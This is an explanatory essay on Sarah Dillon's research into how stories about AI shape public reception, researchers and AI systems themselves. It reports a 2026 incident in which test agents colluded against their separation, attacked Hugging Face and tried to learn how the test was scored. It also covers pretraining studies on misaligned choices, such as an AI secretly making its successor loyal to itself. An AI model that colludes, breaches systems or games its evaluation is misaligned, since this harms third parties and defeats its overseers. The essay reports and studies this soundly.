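# Sarah Dillon on literature, narrative and how stories shape AI

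## Sarah Dillon and the claim that stories affect how AI is received

Sarah Dillon is Professor of Literature and the Public Humanities at the University of Cambridge. She studies modern literature, film and philosophy, and is particularly interested in what people can learn from stories. Since 2017, much of her work has dealt with stories about artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that these stories affect how the public receives AI and what AI researchers work on, and that they enter the systems themselves through names and data. She also thinks governments should draw on expert readers of fiction when they make decisions about technology.

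Dillon came to the subject from literary theory. She read English at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Sussex in 2004 and taught contemporary literature at St Andrews for eight years before returning to Cambridge in 2014, according to her University of Cambridge staff page, *Prof Sarah Dillon*. She began working on AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge research centre where she directed the AI Narrative and Justice programme in 2018–19, according to *Professor Sarah Dillon*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). She now works in the Faculty of English and is writing two books about the mathematician Alan Turing, one of them on the literature that influenced him.

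### The 2018 report

The claim about public reception comes from the AI Narratives project, which Dillon co-led. CFI ran it together with the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. The project's main statement is a short report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which Dillon wrote with six colleagues. It appeared on 11 December 2018, the date on the announcement, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). (A feature on the university's website, the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, puts it in 2019 by mistake.)

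Dillon and her co-authors followed the literary theorist Mieke Bal in defining a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". An AI narrative is then any portrayal of a machine credited with intelligence, including robots, androids, automata and cyborgs. It may be fiction, such as a novel or a film, or non-fiction, such as a news item or a scientist's public talk. The definition is broad enough to cover both a company's advertisement and Homer's *Iliad*. Showing that advertisements change minds would reveal little about whether epic poetry does.

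According to the report, all these narratives combine into a "narrative ecosystem" that influences research on AI, its public reception and its regulation. (Dillon studied the influence on research separately, by interviewing AI researchers.) Stories in such an ecosystem borrow from each other. A British newspaper editor who is short of time illustrates an article on AI safety with a picture of the Terminator because readers will recognise it, and they then associate the article with a film about a killer robot. Film studios prefer projects that resemble past successes, which helps to explain why the Terminator series, begun in 1984, had a sixth film due in 2019.

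The material came from four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. The more than 150 participants included AI scientists, literary scholars, historians, anthropologists, journalists, policymakers and people from business. Participants first asked which narratives were most common and where they came from, then turned to the lessons of earlier technologies. A two-day meeting in July 2017 dealt with myths about AI and the role of the arts and media, and in the last workshop science communicators and artists debated the results. Dillon and her co-authors stated that their write-up was not a systematic review of research. They did not measure how stories affected people. The write-up presents the considered opinion of a large and well-informed group, mostly about Britain and the rest of the English-speaking West.

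The group's first finding was that the AI of popular stories usually has a human body. The group offered several explanations. People in the West tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings as human too. Imagined machines also tend to do human work, like the golden servants that the god Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad*. Films also need actors. As a result, fictional machines often have a sex, with exaggerated features. The Terminator is muscular and aggressive, while Ava in the 2014 film *Ex Machina* looks like a beautiful woman. Exceptions include the Minds, the benevolent and widely distributed machines that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

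Popular stories also tend towards extremes. AI either ends disease, drudgery and war or enslaves and destroys people, and the outcome depends largely on whether humans keep control. At the first workshop, participants heard about an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI. Bad futures suit storytelling better because a perfect world has no conflict. The participants also thought that too few kinds of people write the best-known stories or appear in them. They pointed out that women and people of colour have less access to training, money and influential platforms, and that stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man.

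### How a story is supposed to affect policy

The report cites older technologies as evidence that these stories matter. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that nuclear power would produce energy "too cheap to meter". Promises like this led people to expect quick progress. When progress came more slowly, the disappointment affected policy and investment, and critics were still quoting Strauss decades later. Pictures of mushroom clouds and the thought of invisible radiation also influenced how policymakers weighed the risks of nuclear energy, and therefore how they regulated it.

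The case of genetically modified (GM) crops is different. Supporters told a story about feeding the world, with rice that supplies vitamin A and plants that survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit. GM food became what the Royal Society authors call a lightning rod for people's worries about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism, and these could distract from debate about the risks and benefits of the plants themselves. The authors saw a similarity to AI, which also has great promise and which many people expect a few corporations or nations to control.

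Both accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence for a causal claim. They summarise the experiences of scientists and practitioners who took part in these debates, and nobody compared, for example, two countries with similar reactors and different stories about them. Nuclear power has also had real disasters, at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and it is hard to say how much of the public's fear came from these accidents and how much from images. Corporate ownership of GM crops was a fact about the industry, so people could object to it without having been misled by a story.

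The case studies also concern non-fiction, as the authors acknowledged: an official's promise, news photographs, and the claims of campaigners and companies. This gap matters more for a literary scholar's argument, because the cases give some reason to think that overselling a technology can damage it, but much less reason to think that a film can.

### Testing the argument

Dillon and her co-authors did not lay out their case as a formal argument, but it has roughly this structure:

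1. Most of the public knows little about how AI works.
2. People therefore form their expectations largely from the prevalent stories, along with whatever AI products they have used.
3. Those stories misdescribe AI.
4. Public debate, research funding and regulation suffer as a result.

Public knowledge of AI was patchy at the time. *Scary Robots* reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the UK population. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had also worked on the 2018 report, wrote the paper with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. Of the respondents, 85% had heard of AI. Respondents were asked how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 gave a description. Of these descriptions, 42% mentioned something like computers that think, learn or decide, and a quarter mentioned robots. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many people have since gained the first-hand experience of AI that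 most respondents lacked, though using a chatbot does not amount to understanding one. UK government research on AI skills cites a finding that only 21% of the public feel confident in their ability to use AI in daily life, but this measures confidence rather than understanding.

It is harder to tell whether stories fill the gap. Cave and colleagues showed respondents eight common ideas about the future of AI, made up of four hopes and four matching fears. For instance, they paired the hope of living for ever with the fear of becoming more machine than human. They asked respondents whether they had heard each idea, how they felt about it on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and whether they thought it would come true.

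| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Let people live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Take over everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
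| Alienation | Make people prefer machines to each other | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than humans | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only two of the eight ideas, Ease and Immortality, excited more people than they worried. Gloomy ideas about AI were therefore familiar in Britain, and a good many people found them credible. This does not show that stories had made people gloomy, because the survey asked whether respondents had met each idea "in the media or in conversation", without separating films from news or talk at work. The best-known fear was of machines taking people's place, and people can worry about losing a job without having encountered science fiction. The wording of that item also overlapped, by an oversight, with the item on preferring machines to people. Only 14 respondents mentioned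 fiction when describing AI. They named only films and television series, and mentioned Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* much more often than *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered this number too small to support a conclusion and left the influence of fiction to further work.

One result in the survey counts against this claim. About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and this feeling had no relation to which of the eight ideas they had heard. If stories of unstoppable machines were making people feel helpless, one would expect some relation. The respondents themselves blamed their age, their lack of expertise, big companies, politicians, or the fact that nobody had asked them. This is one comparison in one survey, so it is weak evidence. But the 2018 report lists a similar finding among the main messages from public dialogues about AI. People judge AI by its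 application, and want to know what a system is for, who benefits and whether it is needed. People considering a particular use do not seem to rely on stories like the Terminator to judge it.

Attitudes may also shape stories. Studios sell films that match what audiences already fear, so popular plots would resemble popular worries even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Neither the workshops nor the survey tested which way the influence runs. To do that, researchers would have to show a story to some people but not others and compare the groups' attitudes afterwards, preferably some months later.

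The third premise, that popular stories misdescribe AI, seemed sound in 2018. An early statement of the project's case, the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), contrasted the humanlike machines of popular narratives with the AI of the day, which was helping doctors to detect breast cancer and emergency services to respond to floods. The 2018 report went further, stating that humanlike AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and warning that false fears could distract from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

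In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

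In 2018 most experts would probably have put a story with that plot among the implausible fears. The incident does not prove that machines have acquired humanlike minds, but it does undermine the report's separation of distant fears from present harms. The report listed "the robustness of digital infrastructure" among the real issues that fiction might overshadow, and in this case the threat to infrastructure came from machines slipping out of human control. The report's point about bodies has held up much better, since the agents had none and a public watching for metal skeletons would have been watching for the wrong thing.

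A false story need not do harm. Some workshop participants with experience of nuclear power thought that public fear had helped, because it pushed researchers and operators to build safety into their working culture. The Royal Society report lists among its lessons that extreme fear can have good results if it makes people consider safety early. This is a sensible concession, but it weakens the final step of the argument. If an exaggerated fear can either distort regulation or improve it, showing that a film is inaccurate does not show whether it has done harm.

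The report describes several ways stories might cause damage. Policymakers may absorb popular stories themselves, or respond to them because voters do. They may then stifle a useful technology, spend time regulating something that needs no regulation, or leave a fast-growing industry alone for too long. Hype may also draw research money into a fashionable field at the expense of others. The report presents these as possibilities and gives no example of a law or a grant for AI that a story had changed. The nearest example is Dihal's remark, in the University of Cambridge feature, that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov invented those laws for his fiction, and as Dihal pointed out, there would be no stories if the laws worked. The reference shows that fiction reaches officials, but not whether the Navy did anything differently as a result.

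The project's aim is also somewhat unclear. In its announcement, the Royal Society called for more diverse portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". The report puts more stress on well-founded debate, which is a different goal. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than its developers suggest, a well-founded debate ought to lower public confidence, and a frightening film might contribute to that. The recommendations are modest. Dillon and her co-authors thought that controlling public narratives was neither possible nor desirable, and asked instead for more honesty about uncertainty, a wider range of storytellers and more public dialogue. Those proposals make sense even to someone who doubts that films such as *The Terminator* have influenced ministers. The Royal Society has since archived the project's web page, *AI narratives*, with a notice that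 it may not reflect the society's current position.

### The 2020 book

Dillon, Cave and Dihal later edited a collection, *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. Its sixteen chapters run from Homer to recent film and television. The first seven go period by period up to modernism, and the other nine cover themes such as slavery, parenthood, immortality and sex robots. The publisher's description, which CommBox's *AI narratives* (2020) reproduces, repeats the strong claim that this long history "shapes how the technology is developed, deployed, and regulated". In their introduction, the editors are more cautious and call narratives the "backdrop" against which people develop AI systems and then interpret and assess them, a word that allows for influence without implying that narratives cause what happens.

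Several chapters also suggest that accuracy about technology is the wrong test for a story. Dihal argues that stories of robot uprisings reflect much older accounts of intelligent people used as tools, and are not really about machines. Dillon's own chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and the Sovereign-Governance Game", written with Michael Dillon, is also about power. In a review of the book, Henrickson (2020) sums up the chapter as arguing that AI is simply another player in social games, in governance and in life generally. On this view, a machine joins contests already under way between people and institutions, and a reader can learn something about those contests from a story whose robots could never exist.

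Gabriel Recchia's closing chapter makes the older complaint more precise. Machines in films get out of control because they malfunction or rebel, whereas real systems go wrong by pursuing their instructions too well. For example, a machine told to keep a pancake off the floor throws it as high as it can. Recchia regretted that so few films showed this kind of failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fit his description better than they fit a rebellion, because they were trying to get a good score on a test.

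Jo Lindsay Walton, a scholar of science fiction, has criticised the book. Henrickson admired the individual chapters but found that they repeated each other's examples and paid too little attention to non-fiction, which is odd given how much of the 2018 report's evidence came from non-fiction. She also noticed that the contributors always measured machines against humans, as slaves, superhumans or both, and that none of them dealt adequately with the possibility of a machine with an autonomous intellect.

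## What AI researchers read and how it influences them

Stories might also affect AI through the people who build it. In *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, a post for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, Dillon (2022) argued that engineers very rarely take inventions directly from science fiction, despite the common belief that they do. She added that many of the famous cases are apocryphal or less clear than they seem.

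One of those cases is the communications satellite, which many people credit to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Tweney's *May 25, 1945* told the story under the headline "Sci-Fi Author Predicts Future by Inventing It". Clarke described such a satellite in 1945 in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, while he was an officer in the Royal Air Force. A full technical article followed in October, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*, and Clarke forgot about the letter until broadcasting engineers in Sri Lanka reminded him of it in 1968. He was not the first to propose the orbit, as Tweney acknowledged, and he contributed mainly through publicity. Skogerboe (2020), in *The Godfather of Satellites*, used archives to trace how Clarke promoted satellites for decades to NASA's administrators, the US Congress and the United Nations.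 A science fiction writer therefore influenced the technology, but largely through letters, speeches and articles.

Dillon's other example concerns Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *My real life designs for Arthur C Clarke's space elevator*, Minsky recalled working on a space elevator for about six months with scientists at Livermore, a US government laboratory. The elevator would be a belt of very strong fibre running from the ground to a point above the satellites and back, hauling cargo up like a pulley. A single meteorite could destroy it, so Minsky designed a chain of separate units that was meant to survive an accident. He said nothing came of the idea, and he thought it was probably too risky for anyone to build because thousands of tons of equipment would still be moving at high speed.

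Despite the failure, Clarke's fiction changed how Minsky, a leading AI researcher, spent half a year, though it did not change his work on AI. In *Why I decided to work on the space elevator*, Minsky (2011) said that he had wanted to make science fiction "more real". The Russian engineer Yuri Artsutanov had proposed a space elevator in 1960, but according to Darling, in *space elevator*, few people noticed until Clarke built his 1979 novel *The Fountains of Paradise* around the idea.

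Literary scholars have long believed that literature and science influence each other. In *On the influence of literature on science* (2018), Dillon quoted Aldous Huxley, who wrote in 1963 that this "goes without saying". She also cited G. S. Rousseau's 1978 survey of the field. Rousseau saw no reason to doubt that the influence was mutual, but noticed that scholars had studied only the influence of science on literature in any detail.

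Dillon began studying how literature influences scientists while she was at St Andrews. For a project called What Scientists Read, she, the social scientist Christine Knight and the astronomer turned writer Pippa Goldschmidt interviewed 20 scientists, according to University of Cambridge's *Novel Thoughts*. In University of Cambridge's *Novel Thoughts #1*, Dillon said that many of them had become more open to qualitative research because they valued the knowledge that literature offers. She later looked for this kind of influence, which is subtler than copying a gadget from a novel, among AI researchers.

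### The interview study

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading for *What AI researchers read* (*Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, 2023). The paper, which they called a pilot study, combines the interviews with existing evidence. They counted both the total mentions of each work and the number of interviewees who mentioned it, which helps to distinguish a book that many people named from one that a single person mentioned repeatedly.

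Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that literature plays a role in six areas, the first of which is the focus of research. One interviewee, who worked on network technology, recalled William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, whose hackers move through computer networks as if they were physical spaces. The team already had its research ideas, but the novel made them think about a cooler interface. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, thought Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of how people behave.

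Literature also influences researchers' choice of career. One researcher cited Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, the study of robots that can reason about what they do. The researcher wanted to be a real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in those stories.

Shared reading also helps researchers form a community. A major AI research centre in the UK has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks. Science fiction also gives researchers common references for explaining ideas to colleagues and students. When they talk to the public, they often have to discuss stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, either as examples or to explain why their own work is nothing like them. Some interviewees said these stories had influenced them too.

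The examples for ethical thinking come from further afield. One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films, as well as philosophical writing, to think about minds. Another said that Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped develop an ethical self-consciousness.

The last area is modelling possible societies. Interviewees mentioned Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars. They also mentioned the Bloomsbury group, the circle of London writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, whose lives and books could suggest how people might live without jobs. Dillon regards such stories as narrative models, simplified versions of a possible situation that help people reason about it.

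### How far the interviews can be trusted

Twenty interviews can show that these kinds of influence occur, or at least that researchers believe they do, but not how common each one is. Dillon said the six areas needed further testing with other demographic groups and other sciences.

A larger sample would not solve every problem. Many children who loved Asimov went into other careers, and the study had no comparison group of such readers. Memory is also unreliable. A roboticist asked about novels may recall a childhood favourite as the start of a career that owed more to a good teacher or a funded doctorate. People like their lives to make sense, and an interview about reading encourages them to start their life story with a book.

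A larger survey put a similar question to people at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting. For *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, Stanway (2022) put up a poster there and invited people to place a sticker on a chart. One axis ran from loathing science fiction to loving it, and the other from being indifferent to it to being influenced by it in one's life or career. Of 239 stickers, 93% were on the side of liking science fiction and 69% on the side of influence. The poster was about science fiction, so fans were probably more likely to stop. But 643 people attended in person, so even if no one else was influenced, about a quarter of attendees reported an influence.

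These are still people's own accounts. In a smaller survey of Stanway's research group at Warwick, some colleagues said that their interest in science had come first, and others that the moon landings or factual television had mattered more than fiction. She also described an earlier survey of people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*. About three quarters of respondents said the programme had not affected their education or career. That survey asked about one series and all of science, which may partly explain the difference. Fiction probably did influence some scientists' choice of career, but nobody has a reliable figure for AI.

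Dillon worries that the same shared reading may keep other people out. In the interviews, the stories that most influenced the field appeared to be mainly by white Anglo-American men. One researcher took the names of the communal areas at her research centre as a signal that she ought to read Asimov and Banks. A student who already loves those authors could feel welcome, but someone who has never read them, or who finds nobody like herself in their books, could conclude that AI is for other people.

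This is plausible, but the study was poorly suited to detecting it because all twenty interviewees had become AI researchers. Anyone who had given up computing because it seemed to be meant for Asimov fans would not have been in the sample. To test the idea, researchers would need to interview students who left the subject or never chose it. Stanway had a related concern about the 7% of her respondents who disliked science fiction. A typical astronomy group would contain a few such people, and they could feel isolated if colleagues assumed everyone was a fan. She did not record respondents' sex or ethnicity, so her survey cannot show whether some groups are more likely to feel this way.

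### Talking about the work and changing it

Most of the examples from the interviews are about how researchers think and talk. A scientist can joke about Asimov, explain to a journalist why *The Terminator* is misleading, and still build the same system as a colleague who never reads novels. Ethical reflection could change a project, but in her LSE post Dillon did not name any project that the readers of Flaubert or Tarkovsky had dropped or redesigned.

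The *Neuromancer* example comes closest to showing that fiction changed what someone built, but the novel seems to have affected the look of the work and not its central idea, and the evidence is one researcher's memory. Sketches of the interface from before and after the team read the book would be much better evidence. Dillon also pointed to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* as an influence on virtual reality research. This suggests that fiction may have most to offer in interface design, since a novelist can describe what using a machine would feel like without knowing how to make one.

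Published papers record researchers' references to science fiction without relying on their memories. In *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2018) complained that the evidence linking fiction to particular computing projects was mostly anecdotal, and prepared to analyse 1,400 papers that mention science fiction. In a smaller study, *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) examined 52 papers on how people interact with computers. Sixteen were about design theory, including the use of invented products and stories to explore designs, and ten were about robots or AI.

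Fiction can be part of the method in the design papers, but elsewhere it may be little more than decoration. One paper on devices that people insert into their bodies mentions *The Terminator* and the Cybermen of *Doctor Who*, then says that the concept is no longer confined to science fiction. Counting such references would show how often researchers mention fiction, but would miss an engineer who took an idea from a film without citing it.

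In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay warning of the risks of AI (Kahn, 2026). The essay begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer is asked what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei wrote that his mind keeps going back to this scene.

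Amodei uses the scene as his opening anecdote and echoes it in his essay's title. Adolescents cannot decide not to grow up, so the comparison presents powerful AI as a stage that humanity has to get through, though some people would say that humanity could choose not to build it. A story can therefore influence how a developer presents a decision to the public. The opening does not show whether the film affected any decision at Anthropic, and Amodei may have reached his view first and then remembered a scene that fitted it.

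### Turing's reading

Historians can avoid some of these problems by studying what a scientist wrote at the time. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) studied Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, using about 37,000 documents from his papers and some 450 books from his library. Simon read and translated Greek and Roman tragedies. Wiscomb interpreted his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in the light of those plays, and argued that Simon carried the book's picture of the individual into Logic Theorist, his early AI program. If Wiscomb is right, literature influenced working software. Historians can establish from the papers what Simon read, but the link between the tragedies and his theory of administration depends on Wiscomb's interpretation.

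Dillon is now studying Turing's reading. In July 2026 she published an article in *The Review of English Studies* on "Pryce's Buoy", an unfinished short story by Turing that survives as six handwritten pages at King's College, Cambridge. Nobody had fully transcribed and studied it before, according to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story*. The short story follows Alec Pryce, a homosexual scientist known for an invention he made in his twenties, as he picks up a poor young man called Ron Miller. They go to a restaurant, and the text breaks off mid-sentence. Dillon reads Alec as Turing and the plot as a version of the encounter in late 1951 that led to Turing's arrest and conviction for gross indecency.

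Dillon's main discovery is that Turing closely copied one section of Angus Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After* when he wrote his story. Wilson had worked at Bletchley Park at the same time as Turing. His novel was published in July 1952, and Dillon thinks Turing wrote the story late that year or early in 1953. In both, the events come in the same order, some phrases are the same or nearly so, and the narrator moves between the two men's minds. Turing also added material, such as Ron's thoughts about an acquaintance who does better with rich men.

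This is much firmer evidence of influence than an interview, because other scholars can compare the two texts. But it shows that a novel influenced Turing's fiction, not his work on machines. His best-known paper on AI, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", dates from 1950, before Wilson's novel and the arrest, so neither can have influenced it.

Dillon's larger claim covers the period from May 1949, when early computers in Manchester and Cambridge were coming into use, to Turing's death in June 1954. According to her University of Cambridge staff page, her planned book *Turing's Literature* presents his major contributions in these years as "humanistic rather than scientific". The 1950 paper gives this claim some support, since Turing published it in a philosophy journal, based it on a parlour game and included an imagined conversation about a Shakespeare sonnet. His other major paper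 of the period, from 1952, is harder to reconcile with the claim because it is science by any ordinary definition. In it he used differential equations to explain how chemical reactions could produce patterns in living things.

The words "rather than" also fit poorly with Dillon's own view. Speaking about the short story, she told the University of Cambridge that people should stop treating the literary and the scientific as "binary opposites". A claim that Turing's late work was humanistic as well as scientific would be easier to defend, and it would still change the usual account of how AI began.

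Much of the evidence for the larger claim has not yet been published. The chapter "What Turing Read" is due in spring 2027 in *The Cambridge Companion to Literature and Artificial Intelligence*, and Dillon's two books on Turing are in preparation. *Turing and Me* will mix biography with memoir, and its description on her University of Cambridge page mentions similarities between his life and hers that she has found "or perhaps invented". The scholarly case will rest on *Turing's Literature*, in which Dillon would need to connect particular books to Turing's arguments about machines as closely as she has connected Wilson's novel to "Pryce's Buoy".

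## How stories enter AI systems through names and training text

A story can also end up in an AI system itself. Developers may take the system's name from a play, or train it on text that includes novels, film reviews and arguments about killer robots. Dillon raised both possibilities before ChatGPT appeared. She studied the names, but others ran the experiments on training text.

### The Eliza effect

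In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating people's words back to them. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program swapped the pronouns and returned the statement. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

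In 1995, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter described what he called the Eliza effect, in which people see "far more understanding than is warranted" in words that a computer has strung together. He blamed researchers' colourful descriptions of their programs and uncritical journalists, but insisted that the distortion was "inadvertent". In *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (2020), Dillon pointed out that Hofstadter had contradicted himself a few pages later. There he wrote that all AI researchers, himself included, want to brag about their programs, and that vague descriptions let readers draw conclusions that benefit the researchers. Dillon concluded that researchers use the effect deliberately, as hype.

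Dillon thinks debunking can be hype too. Hofstadter had his own programs to promote, and warning against his rivals' inflated claims made his work look more objective than theirs. He admitted that his book might exaggerate in the same way, but said his programs dealt with such simple problems that nobody could make grandiose claims for them.

Weizenbaum wanted to explain how ELIZA worked so that its "magic crumbles away", yet he gave it a human name. The name comes from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's 1913 play *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak like a lady. Weizenbaum said he chose it because a "teacher" could keep improving the program's language. Dillon thinks this explanation makes the choice worse, because it presents the program as a pupil. She objects to the term "machine learning" for the same reason.

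Dillon also sees a pattern in the names, in which whoever has less power is female. The program is the female ELIZA when its male programmer controls it. It becomes DOCTOR, which Dillon reads as male, in the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, where a woman unhappy about her boyfriend and her father consults it. Weizenbaum's most famous example of someone affected by the program was also a woman in a subordinate job, his secretary. She had watched him work on it for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

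Dillon's reading of DOCTOR as male is the weakest part of the argument. ELIZA was the general program and DOCTOR was one script for it, so the names referred to different things, and Weizenbaum called the program "it". Dillon points out that men dominated American psychotherapy at the time, that a man, Carl Rogers, had developed the style of therapy the program imitated, and that the name recalls Shaw's Henry Higgins. These points make a male association likely, but they don't show that Weizenbaum had it in mind.

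### What *Pygmalion* adds

Weizenbaum took from the play only the idea that speech can improve. Dillon thinks he missed what the play is about. Higgins, an expert in phonetics, bets that he can pass Liza off as a duchess. When his friend Pickering asks whether Liza has feelings, Higgins says she has none "that we need bother about". He wins the bet, but by then Liza is keeping track of his appointments and fetching his slippers, and he hardly notices. She tells him that if he misses her voice he can turn on his gramophone, which has no feelings to hurt.

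The critic Nicholas Grene sees the play as the story of Liza's independence, but Dillon is less hopeful. In the last scene Higgins tells Liza to order a ham and buy him gloves, and she has already dealt with the ham. Dillon argues from this that people with power decide who counts as fully human, and that they can treat a woman as a useful object even after she has objected.

She applied the argument to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. Their makers gave most of them female names and voices, and called them "she" in marketing. Companies tended to make digital advisers on law, money or medicine male. They had a commercial reason, since users in market research preferred female voices for help and trusted male voices more as authorities. Dillon worries that a household that gives orders to a female machine all day will find it more natural for women to serve. In the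 2019 report *AI and Gender*, she and Clementine Collett had set out four challenges that AI posed to gender equality and proposed research on them.

The comparison with Liza is limited because she is a person, and Higgins treats her as a thing. Users treat voice assistants as people, but as far as anyone knows, nobody wrongs a thing like Alexa by ordering it about. The harm therefore has to come through what users learn about women. The research Dillon cited on users' preferences shows that the stereotype already existed, but not that assistants strengthen it.

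### Intent and names

Hofstadter's admission partly supports Dillon, because it shows that researchers gain from the Eliza effect and that at least one of them knew it. It doesn't show that they intended to mislead, since a researcher who writes carelessly about a favourite program could cause the same misunderstanding. Her point about debunking fits Hofstadter, who had competitors, better than Weizenbaum, who was playing down his own invention, and a correction can be true even if it is self-interested.

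It is also unclear how much a program's name influences whether people credit it with a mind. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what the program was, and she would probably still have asked him to leave the room if its name had been duller. Dillon noted that a voice can produce this effect whatever its gender, because people's brains respond to artificial speech much as they do to human speech. In a later paper on ChatGPT, she and her co-authors identified the chatbot's use of "I" as another cause. People credit ChatGPT with a mind even though it doesn't have a human name. To isolate the effect of names, researchers could give different groups the same chatbot under different names and ask each group how much the chatbot understood.

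In an earlier talk on the same material, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*, Dillon (2019) claimed more broadly that the case demonstrated how literary narratives help to shape the development, reception and impact of technology. The essay best supports the part of this claim about reception. Weizenbaum took ELIZA's name from *Pygmalion*, but there is no sign that he would have written different code if he had never heard of the play.

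### Stories in training text

Fiction can affect how language models behave. In the University of Cambridge feature on the AI Narratives project, Dillon asked, "Who is telling AI its narratives?" She also asked which novels people were choosing to "teach" AI morality, and suggested that more diverse books and films about AI could improve the data used in real systems.

A large language model learns by predicting which word, or part of a word, comes next in a passage. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. This stage, called pretraining, uses an enormous amount of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings to turn the model into an assistant.

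A model that has only been pretrained has no settled character. If a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant, it continues with whatever its training text makes likely for an AI, and people have written a great deal about AIs that lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model may behave badly because its training text led it to predict that AIs do.

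Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

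They then gave each version 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the new system loyal to the old one. The added documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
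|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI can therefore change how a model answers, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Part of the difference remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples.

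After post-training, the version with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one, which fits the theory badly. Tice and colleagues suggested that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They also had the resources to train each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Whether fiction does the work

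The added documents included science fiction passages and plot summaries, but also research papers, news reports and textbook chapters, so the main result is about writing on AI in general. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used fiction alone. They wrote a kind AI into out-of-copyright books, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a loyal machine companion. They also tried 28,872 new stories about a virtuous artificial being. Both collections did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas, which counts against the idea that any pleasant story about a robot will help. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and the dilemma documents also resembled the test.

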